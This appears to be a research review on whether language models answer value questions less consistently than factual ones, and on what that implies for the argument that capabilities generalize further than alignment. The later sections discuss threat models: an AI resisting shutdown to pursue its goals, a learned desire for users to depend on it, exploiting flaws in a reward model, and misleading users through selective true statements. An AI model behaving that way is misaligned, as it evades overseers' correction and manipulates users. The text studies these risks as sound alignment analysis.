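Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared models' questionnaire answers with the kind of replies users receive. They gave eight open models (4 to 235 billion parameters) two versions of a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten basic values. They then took 104 real queries, each with five ready-made replies, and measured how likely each model was to write those replies. An earlier study had asked 681 people how closely the replies matched their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a value if people who held that value tended to rate it as a close match.

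A model's score for a value is the average log-probability of the replies that express it. The average is taken first within each query and then across all queries that have such a reply, so each of these queries counts equally, however many of its replies express the value.

The two questionnaires ranked the ten values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. The replies had a correlation of only 0.31 with the longer questionnaire and 0.28 with the shorter one. For individual models, the correlation between the replies and the longer questionnaire ranged from −0.08 to 0.72.

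The replies may not contain a stable ranking of values for the questionnaire to match. On the longer questionnaire, the value that an item measures explained 53% of the variation in a model's ratings, but for the replies, value explained only about 4%, no more than random labels would. If replies that express benevolence score no more alike than replies picked at random, their average is a poor measure of how much the model favours benevolence and will correlate weakly with anything.

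Song and colleagues conclude that consistent questionnaire answers are poor evidence of a stable disposition. Also, the probability of a fixed text may depend mostly on its length and style. They found the same gap after adjusting for length, but not for style. The values did show faintly in human ratings of the same replies, explaining 8% of the variation, compared with 2% for random labels.

Their results on training are harder to attribute to noise. In four pairs of base and trained models, training raised questionnaire scores for socially desirable values and traits in 11 of 12 comparisons. The corresponding reply scores rose in seven and fell in five. Across all ten values, the changes in the questionnaire and reply profiles had an average cosine similarity of −0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The reply profiles changed in similar ways from one pair to another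 (cosine similarity 0.78), so the changes weren't random. However, all the models scored the same replies, and training may have made them all favour the same style.

One reason for the difference is that questionnaire items, such as the personality item "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature", make it obvious what they measure. When Song and colleagues asked models whether an item measured a given value or trait, the models did well on questionnaire items (0.69 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1) and badly on the replies (0.09). Rewriting the items to hide their purpose weakened the pattern in personality ratings for all eight models, but in value ratings for only five, a result that could be due to chance.

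Personas also affected answers in the two formats differently. When a prompt gave the model an age, gender, political orientation or level of education, its answers to the longer questionnaire shifted in roughly the way human groups differ, with an average similarity of 0.60. The scores for its replies shifted too, but these shifts bore almost no resemblance to human group differences, with a similarity of −0.03. The large persona effects found with political questionnaires may therefore be weak evidence of how a model with the same persona would answer ordinary queries.

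### Ratings and choices about the same situation

Questionnaires and user queries differ in subject as well as format. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) removed the difference in subject by using the same 5,144 situations in every format. Models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between two responses with each pair shown in both orders, and wrote their own answers. The table gives the median rank correlation between the resulting value profiles for the 17 model configurations with complete data.

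| Formats compared | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |

Free answers match ratings and choices less well than those two match each other, but the scoring favours this result. Ratings and choices concern the same prewritten responses, so any mistake in labelling the values in those responses affects both profiles in the same way. Free answers need new labels, and the main automatic scorer found a value in only 53% of them. Two scorers had rank correlations of only 0.31 and 0.46 with a third on the same texts. No configuration had enough labelled text to meet the study's standard for claiming that its free answers share a profile with its ratings or choices.

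Comparing ratings with choices requires no labels. A typical configuration chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counted as half. Chetvergov and colleagues also had models choose between their own earlier free answer and a prewritten response. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model always chose its own answer, whichever response came first, the median was 0.79. Models' choices therefore seem related to their free answers, although models may simply prefer their own style.

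People show a similar gap between what they say they value and what they choose. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten large models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the longer Schwartz questionnaire and 15,000 multiple-choice questions about how to act in situations from Reddit. The values shown in the questionnaire answers and those shown in the choices correlated at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for 47 human participants. Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, found only weak correlations between models' values and their preferred actions, however they measured the values.

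The choices in Huang and colleagues' test may depend more on the options than on who is choosing. Every pair of models had choice profiles that correlated at 0.99 or more, and the models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the human average. If the cautious action is usually the better advice, any sensible respondent will appear to value security, whatever they say in a questionnaire. Individual people differed from one another much more than the models did. When a scenario came up again with its options reordered, people made the same choice only 69.4% of the time.

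To conclude that a model's ratings and choices conflict, one first needs to know how much each varies when the same prompt is repeated. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran each prompt ten times on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of questions whose answer changed at least once.

| Model | Questionnaire ratings | Choices of action |
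|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.5% | 27.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.4% |

GLM4-9B changed its rating of every questionnaire item but never changed an action. If one of its ratings conflicts with an action, the conflict might disappear in another run. Du and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more because they have six options while actions have two, and a one-point change in a rating may mean very little.

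All these actions are still answers about imagined situations. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream* (2026) also examines how models perform tasks. The models' stated preferences reliably predicted the advice they gave but didn't consistently predict how well they performed. The preferences had no detectable effect on complex tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The models may still be consistent, since a good assistant should work equally hard on things it doesn't prefer.

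### Allowing "it depends"

The size of the gap also depends on whether a model is allowed to decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract. They then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas about AI systems. In some runs, the model had to choose one side. In others, it could also answer that the two sides were equal or that it depended on the situation, and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking.

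| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions raised the rank correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Its choices in the dilemmas were the same in both cases, so the increase came entirely from how the researchers asked about its values.

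Sixteen values form 120 pairs. Suppose a model has a firm preference in 48 of them and would answer that the other 72 depend on circumstances. Forced choice makes it pick a winner in all 120, so slight cues in the wording can decide most of the comparisons behind its ranking. Leaving out the 72 keeps only the firm preferences. The actual share of neutral answers to the abstract questions ranged from 48% to 100% across models.

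In the dilemmas, the same freedom has the opposite effect, because many models answered "depends" or "equal" so often that too few decisions remained to rank 16 values reliably. A correlation near zero then reflects the lack of data and is not evidence that a model acts against its stated values.

The extra options may not be the only reason for the improvement on abstract questions, because Mahajan and colleagues also wrote a more uniform set of questions for the version with neutral answers. Their baseline reproduced an earlier protocol with more varied wording. Still, the choice of method can change the conclusions. Among 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models had a better match when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (correlation 0.58), but not when the questions forced a choice (−0.20).

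Giving a model its own stated ranking and telling it to follow that ranking in the dilemmas didn't reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it. But a ranking of abstract values may be a poor guide to a particular case. Someone who generally puts truthfulness before care can reasonably make an exception for a frightened patient.

### Words, deeds and economic theory

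*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers both questions about values and questions with textbook answers. Its benchmark has 1,225 pairs of two-option questions. The "word" question asks for a view, such as whether children should learn to compete or cooperate. The "deed" question puts the model in a situation, such as planning activities at a summer camp, where each action corresponds to one of the views. For economic theory, the word question instead tests a concept and the deed question applies it. One pair asks whether GDP counts final or intermediate goods, then how much a car sale adds to GDP when the carmaker bought the tyres from another company.

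The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the two answers matched. Guessing would give 50%. The last row is the mean of all 12 models tested.

| Model | Opinions (509 pairs) | Non-ethical values (115) | Ethical values (500) | Economic theory (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 67% | 84% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | 62% | 77% | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 70% | 56% | 69% | 74% |
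| Llama 3 70B, trained | 76% | 69% | 84% | 64% |
| Mean of 12 models | 65% | 60% | 69% | 56% |

Economic theory has the lowest average score. It scores lower than ethical values in 11 of the 12 models and lower than opinions in 10. At face value, this is the reverse of Kamal and colleagues' finding that factual answers are more consistent.

But the economics questions also test ability. If a model gets 90% of the definitions and 60% of the applications right, and the errors are independent, its answers will match in $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 58\%$ of pairs, which is GPT-3.5's score. A model that defines GDP correctly and then gets the sum wrong hasn't contradicted its definition. Choosing an activity for a summer camp requires no comparable calculation. With only 101 pairs, each economics score is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points either way.

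The differences among the value questions are easier to interpret. Answers match more closely on ethical values than on opinions, which fits Moore and colleagues' finding that models are more consistent about uncontroversial topics. The ethical questions come from a collection of everyday moral norms, and Xu and colleagues classify them as having definite answers, while the opinion questions come from debates with reasonable arguments on both sides.

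Xu and colleagues also claim that training models to follow instructions and human preferences makes their words and deeds less consistent. The claim depends on a probability-based score, which fell after training in all five pairs of base and trained models. Like Moore and colleagues' measure, this score favours base models that give every option close to even odds. The share of matching answers, however, rose in three of the five pairs, fell by one point in Llama 2, and fell clearly only in ChatGLM3, from 65% to 54%.

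A further experiment trained models to reverse either their stated views or their actions on questions about opinions and non-ethical values. The trained answers changed far more often than the corresponding answers in the other format, many of which moved the wrong way. The experiment didn't cover economic theory, so it doesn't show whether a correction to a fact would carry over to the other format any better.

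### Facts with and without answer options

A closer factual counterpart would be to ask a model the same question twice, once with options and once without, and check whether the two answers agree. Even then, some answers would change because options allow guessing. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the obscure questions in SimpleQA correctly without options. If it had four options and guessed at random on the rest, its score would rise by about 15 percentage points without any gain in knowledge. Guessing would add very little on capital cities, because the model would already answer almost all of those questions correctly.

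Forced choice thus hides "I don't know" on factual questions much as it hides "it depends" on value questions. Without these options, a comparison would partly measure how many of the facts the model knows and how many of the value questions it has a firm view on. With them, it would also have to report how often the model uses them, since a model may do so often. LLaMA-3.1 8B, for example, refused to answer many SimpleQA questions.

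## Why values might be less consistent, and what that would show

Models seem somewhat less consistent about values than about facts, and there are four main possible explanations. Value questions have no answer key to train on. A model's preferred answer to a value question may lead the alternatives by a smaller margin. Training after pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) may teach models to hedge and defer on contested topics. Survey formats may exaggerate the difference. The small-margin explanation fits the most results, and the missing answer key probably matters mainly because it leaves margins small.

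If language models were less consistent about values than about facts, that would be only weak evidence for the broader claim that reality corrects an AI system's beliefs but not its values, because consistency tests mostly measure what a model states and the claim is about what a system wants.

### Does the missing answer key matter?

Developers can check a model's answer to a mathematics problem and reward it only if it is right. For a question about euthanasia, they have to rely on people's preferences or written principles. If this difference in training were the main reason models are less consistent about values, they should be consistent on questions with correct answers and inconsistent on the rest. But Khatun and Brown found almost twice as many flips on common misconceptions, which have correct answers, as on controversies. Moore and colleagues found models much more consistent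 on uncontroversial matters of opinion, such as national parks, than on controversial ones.

Developers also don't seem to need an answer key to train a model to be more consistent, though they may need one to make it right. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues more than halved a small model's order flips on ambiguous dilemmas by rewarding arguments that the model itself preferred, but the model got slightly worse at identifying the moral of a fable.

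Pretraining text doesn't come with the correct answers marked, for facts or for values. A model learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia because nearly all texts on the subject agree. Texts about euthanasia disagree, so a model that predicts them well will give some probability to each side. This would also explain the exceptions, since texts mostly agree on the value judgment that murder is wrong, and often repeat a misconception about the facts of weightlessness in orbit. Consistency may therefore depend more on agreement in the training text than on whether a correct answer exists. This is a conjecture, because none of the studies measured how divided the training text was.

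### How small margins produce unequal consistency

Let $m$ be the margin of a model's answer, and suppose that rewording adds normally distributed noise $\varepsilon$ with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The answer flips if the noise outweighs the margin:

$$P(\text{flip}) = P(m + \varepsilon < 0) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, a margin of 2 gives a flip rate of 2.3% and a margin of 0.5 gives 31%. The rewording disturbs both answers equally, but one is much closer to the tipping point.

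A modest difference in the number of close calls is enough to produce the gap that Kamal and colleagues found. Suppose close calls have a margin of 0.5 and all other questions have a margin of 2. If 13% of the factual questions and 21% of the value questions are close calls, the flip rates are about 6% and 8%, close to the inconsistency they measured for changes to wording and spelling. Those 13% of factual questions produce about two thirds of the factual flips, which would fit GPT-5's failures on reworded questions clustering on a minority of facts.

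Controversial topics and half-known facts both fit the model well. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, Faghih and colleagues found the highest disagreement rate, 31.8%, for a language model that answered 49.2% of the original questions correctly. The rate was 24.3% for a language model that answered 30.0% correctly and 7.7% for one that answered 94.4% correctly. The weakest model's rate is lower than the 31.8% peak partly because the scoring treats all wrong answers as the same. The fall in disagreement as language models master the material is the reliable part of the pattern.

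Ambiguous cases give more mixed results. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had models compare two arguments, swapping the order changed the models' choices less often as human preferences became clearer. By the formula, these flip rates imply that $m/\sigma$ rose from about 1.0 to 1.9 for the large model and from about 0.4 to 0.7 for the small one. The conversion is rough because the formula treats noise as random, while a preference for one position is systematic. It also can't show whether the small model had smaller margins or noisier preferences, since the flip rate depends only on their ratio.

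Chandak and colleagues, on the other hand, found almost no relation between how much a model varied on a clinical case and how much physicians disagreed about it. They chose only cases with two reasonable answers, which makes such a relation hard to detect. A model can also have a firm answer to a question that divides people.

Studies that measure a model's own uncertainty provide more direct evidence:

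- On moral questions, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found more flips on posts where the model's verdict already varied between runs.
- On political questions, Chen and colleagues found that models which gave one vote nearly all the probability changed few votes.
- On factual questions, Liu and colleagues found that answers of "uncertain" were the most likely to change under user pressure.

But Xu and colleagues found that misleading text could make a model change its answers to many factual questions it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Once every run gives the same answer, more runs can't distinguish a large margin from a very large one. Misleading text also pushes toward a particular answer, unlike the noise in the formula. The most important test of this explanation would be to measure margins and flips for both kinds of question in the same models, which nobody seems to have done.

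The assumption of equal noise looks doubtful. In Kamal and colleagues' experiment, synonyms, spelling errors and paraphrased instructions all left factual answers equally consistent, at 93.8%. If each change disturbed value questions as much as factual ones, the three scores for value questions should also be equal, but they were 93.3% for synonyms, 91.7% for spelling errors and 88.8% for paraphrased instructions. This reasoning holds however the margins are distributed, provided that the noise has the same general shape and each change had the same number of versions. So paraphrased instructions probably disturb value questions more than factual ones, perhaps because they sometimes change what a survey question asks for.

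### Does later training teach hedging and deference?

Moore and colleagues found that base models were generally more consistent than the chat versions trained from them, which suggests that later training is one source of inconsistency. They don't settle on a cause because they couldn't examine the training data.

Hedging is a plausible cause of inconsistency about values. If people reward balanced answers on contested topics, training may make a model more likely to answer "it depends" than to take either side. A forced choice removes that answer and leaves two options with similar probabilities. This would explain why the chat version of Llama 3 was consistent on women's rights but not on euthanasia, while its base version was about equally consistent on both.

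The experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues offers some support. Their training made the small model's choices more consistent and its advice more direct. By its own scoring, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%, although a larger judge model found a drop only about half as large. Adding four worked examples to the prompt reduced order flips even further and almost eliminated indirect replies, though the examples may have helped partly by making the task clearer. But less hedging didn't make the model more independent. With these examples, it accepted the user's framing of a dispute in 29.0% of posts, up from 5.2%.

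The comparison with base models is also weaker than it looks, because Moore and colleagues used a measure that gives higher consistency scores to models whose answers stay close to even odds. Faulborn and colleagues compared average political positions instead and found base models much less consistent than models given further training.

Deference could explain some changes under user pressure, but Seo and colleagues found that models also defer on facts. Deference can't explain the large gap that Kamal and colleagues found when the format changed, because a change in spacing or capitalization gives the model no opinion to defer to.

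### Do survey formats exaggerate the difference?

Several results suggest that the gap comes partly from how the questions are asked. Changes to option order, format and labels account for 79% of the summed gap in Kamal and colleagues' experiment. Survey scales also have neighbouring options, so a model can change its answer without switching between agreement and disagreement. Bonagiri and colleagues used open-ended questions and found equal consistency scores for moral and factual questions, although their measure was crude and their factual questions were hard.

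Moore and colleagues, however, found that chat models were usually somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones. Across related questions on the same topic, Yi was 27% more consistent with multiple choice when tested in Chinese, and a Stability AI model was 57% more consistent when tested in Japanese. Llama 2 was the exception and was 20% less consistent with multiple choice.

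Some of that difference may come from scoring. Another model classified which side each open-ended answer supported, and any mistakes would look like inconsistency. The tests also left out factual questions, so they can't show how the format affects the gap between facts and values. For now, the survey format is a good explanation for part of the gap Kamal and colleagues found, but not for inconsistency about values in general.

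### The argument from reality's feedback

None of these explanations requires a deep difference between beliefs and values, but *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022), an influential argument about AI risk, claims that there is one. Soares expects capabilities to generalize further than alignment. Capabilities are a system's abilities to understand the world and carry out plans, and alignment means pursuing the goals its developers intended. A property generalizes if it persists in situations unlike those in training.

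Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, had already given the main reason values might be less consistent than factual beliefs. When a belief is wrong, he writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions" (quoted in Byrnes 2025, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*). But a system can have bad goals without making wrong predictions, so nothing similar corrects its goals.

Soares adds that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, because the same logic underlies them all. He argues that systems therefore tend to develop good capabilities whatever their goals, while nothing similar pulls them toward the goals that developers want. He also expects increasing capability to undermine earlier safety training, since a system can pursue almost any goal better if nobody shuts it down.

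*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the company Goodfire AI, illustrates the difference with two flaws learned in training. The first is a belief that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with 2. If a model relies on this belief while simulating a bridge, its results will conflict with one another or the program will fail, so it has a reason to find the mistake. The second is a desire for people to depend on the model, which came from training meant to make it kind. This desire doesn't make any program fail, and although the model may decide to get rid of it, it will be judging the desire by its other desires, which may also be flawed.

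Supporters also point to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but it gave them a desire for sex rather than a desire to spread their genes. When people became clever enough to invent contraception, they still wanted sex but could avoid reproducing. The analogy is disputed, and Byrnes considers evolution too unlike AI training to support detailed lessons. He also summarizes the reply that the original goal has partly survived, because people still have children and haven't gone extinct.

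### Millidge's opposite case

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Millidge, 2024) argues that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about. People can judge a situation long before they know how to create it, and young children know what they want before they can get it. In mathematics, checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. A cautious system can also treat outcomes it is unsure about as bad, while uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to work around.

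He also notes that developers often build a reward model, which scores another model's outputs, by attaching a small component to a large language model. He takes the component's small size as evidence that judging is easy. He also argues that because people write about values constantly, a model learns them largely as a by-product of learning to predict text.

The point about text is the strongest. A model that predicts that most people approve of murder will predict text badly, so training corrects its errors about what people value. The point about size is weaker, because the small component relies on everything the large model has learned. The comparison with proofs is also imperfect, since moral judgments often lack the fixed standard of correctness that proofs have.

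The judging experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues partly supports him. When the models chose the same argument in both orders, the small model matched the human preference almost as often as the large one (78.5% versus 80.4% of the time). But the small model left a third of the pairs undecided, compared with about a tenth for the large model. These were judgments of argument quality, though, and only indirectly of values.

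Millidge acknowledges that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that also learns by trial and error, and he warns that a system trained hard against a reward model may find flaws in that model. He and Soares disagree less directly than their titles suggest, because his best arguments show that AI systems will understand human values, while Soares doubts that they will pursue them. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* likewise states that the main obstacle isn't confusion about what the trainers want. Byrnes similarly argues that the optimistic case works if a system is robustly motivated to be helpful, but that the case leaves open whether it is.

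### Which steps do consistency data bear on?

Consistency data are most directly relevant to whether models have a settled understanding of human values. Millidge's claim that values can be learned from text gains support if a model gives the same sensible answer to a moral question however it is worded. The low flip rates for carefully paraphrased dilemmas are encouraging. But an answer can be consistent and wrong, so a study also has to compare the answers with a standard outside the model, such as widely shared moral judgments.

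The data are much weaker evidence about whether a model will act on what it states. A model can state that lying is wrong and still lie. Huang and colleagues found that models' questionnaire answers only loosely matched their choices, and those choices were themselves hypothetical.

The argument from reality's feedback also doesn't clearly predict that answers about values will change with the wording. The main concern behind it is that a wrong value will persist because nothing corrects it. People's taste for good food, another of Soares's examples, is very stable, and describing the food differently won't turn that taste into a desire to spread one's genes. In the margin model, a lack of correction could leave a language model with a small margin, or with a large margin in favour of the wrong answer. Only the small margin would show up as inconsistency, but the large one may be more dangerous.

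Soares wrote in advance that success at answering moral questions would be little evidence either way about alignment. If the same is true of consistency, a gap in consistency between values and facts can't be strong evidence for his view. Suppose the chance of finding a gap is 60% if he is right and 55% if he is wrong. Finding one would multiply the odds that he is right by only $0.60/0.55 = 1.09$, and finding none would multiply them by $0.40/0.45 = 0.89$. He names other things that could change his mind, such as systems passing certain capability thresholds without the break he expects. But he admits that people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late.

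Some variation in values is also appropriate. A good doctor may recommend different treatments to patients who want different things, and Moore and colleagues note that a model simulating a population should vary its answers. But the variation should depend on something relevant. They added the name of a value, such as "universalism", to questionnaire items. Names unrelated to an item changed the answers more than the relevant name did, which looks more like noise than sensitivity to context.

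The line between claims that get corrected against reality and claims that don't may not match the line between facts and values. Byrnes points out that chess and formal mathematics have perfect external checks, while macroeconomics, military strategy and law do not. A model's selection of facts can also escape correction. Banyas and colleagues note that true statements can mislead through their framing, and a model could show each user a different selection of true statements without ever making a false prediction.

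Experiments with reasoning come closest to testing whether models correct themselves. Reasoning made the largest Qwen-3 model more consistent on competition mathematics but less consistent on obscure facts, and its effect on moral comparisons varied between models. In these tests, obscure facts resembled values more than mathematics, as one would expect if consistency depends on whether the model can check its answer.
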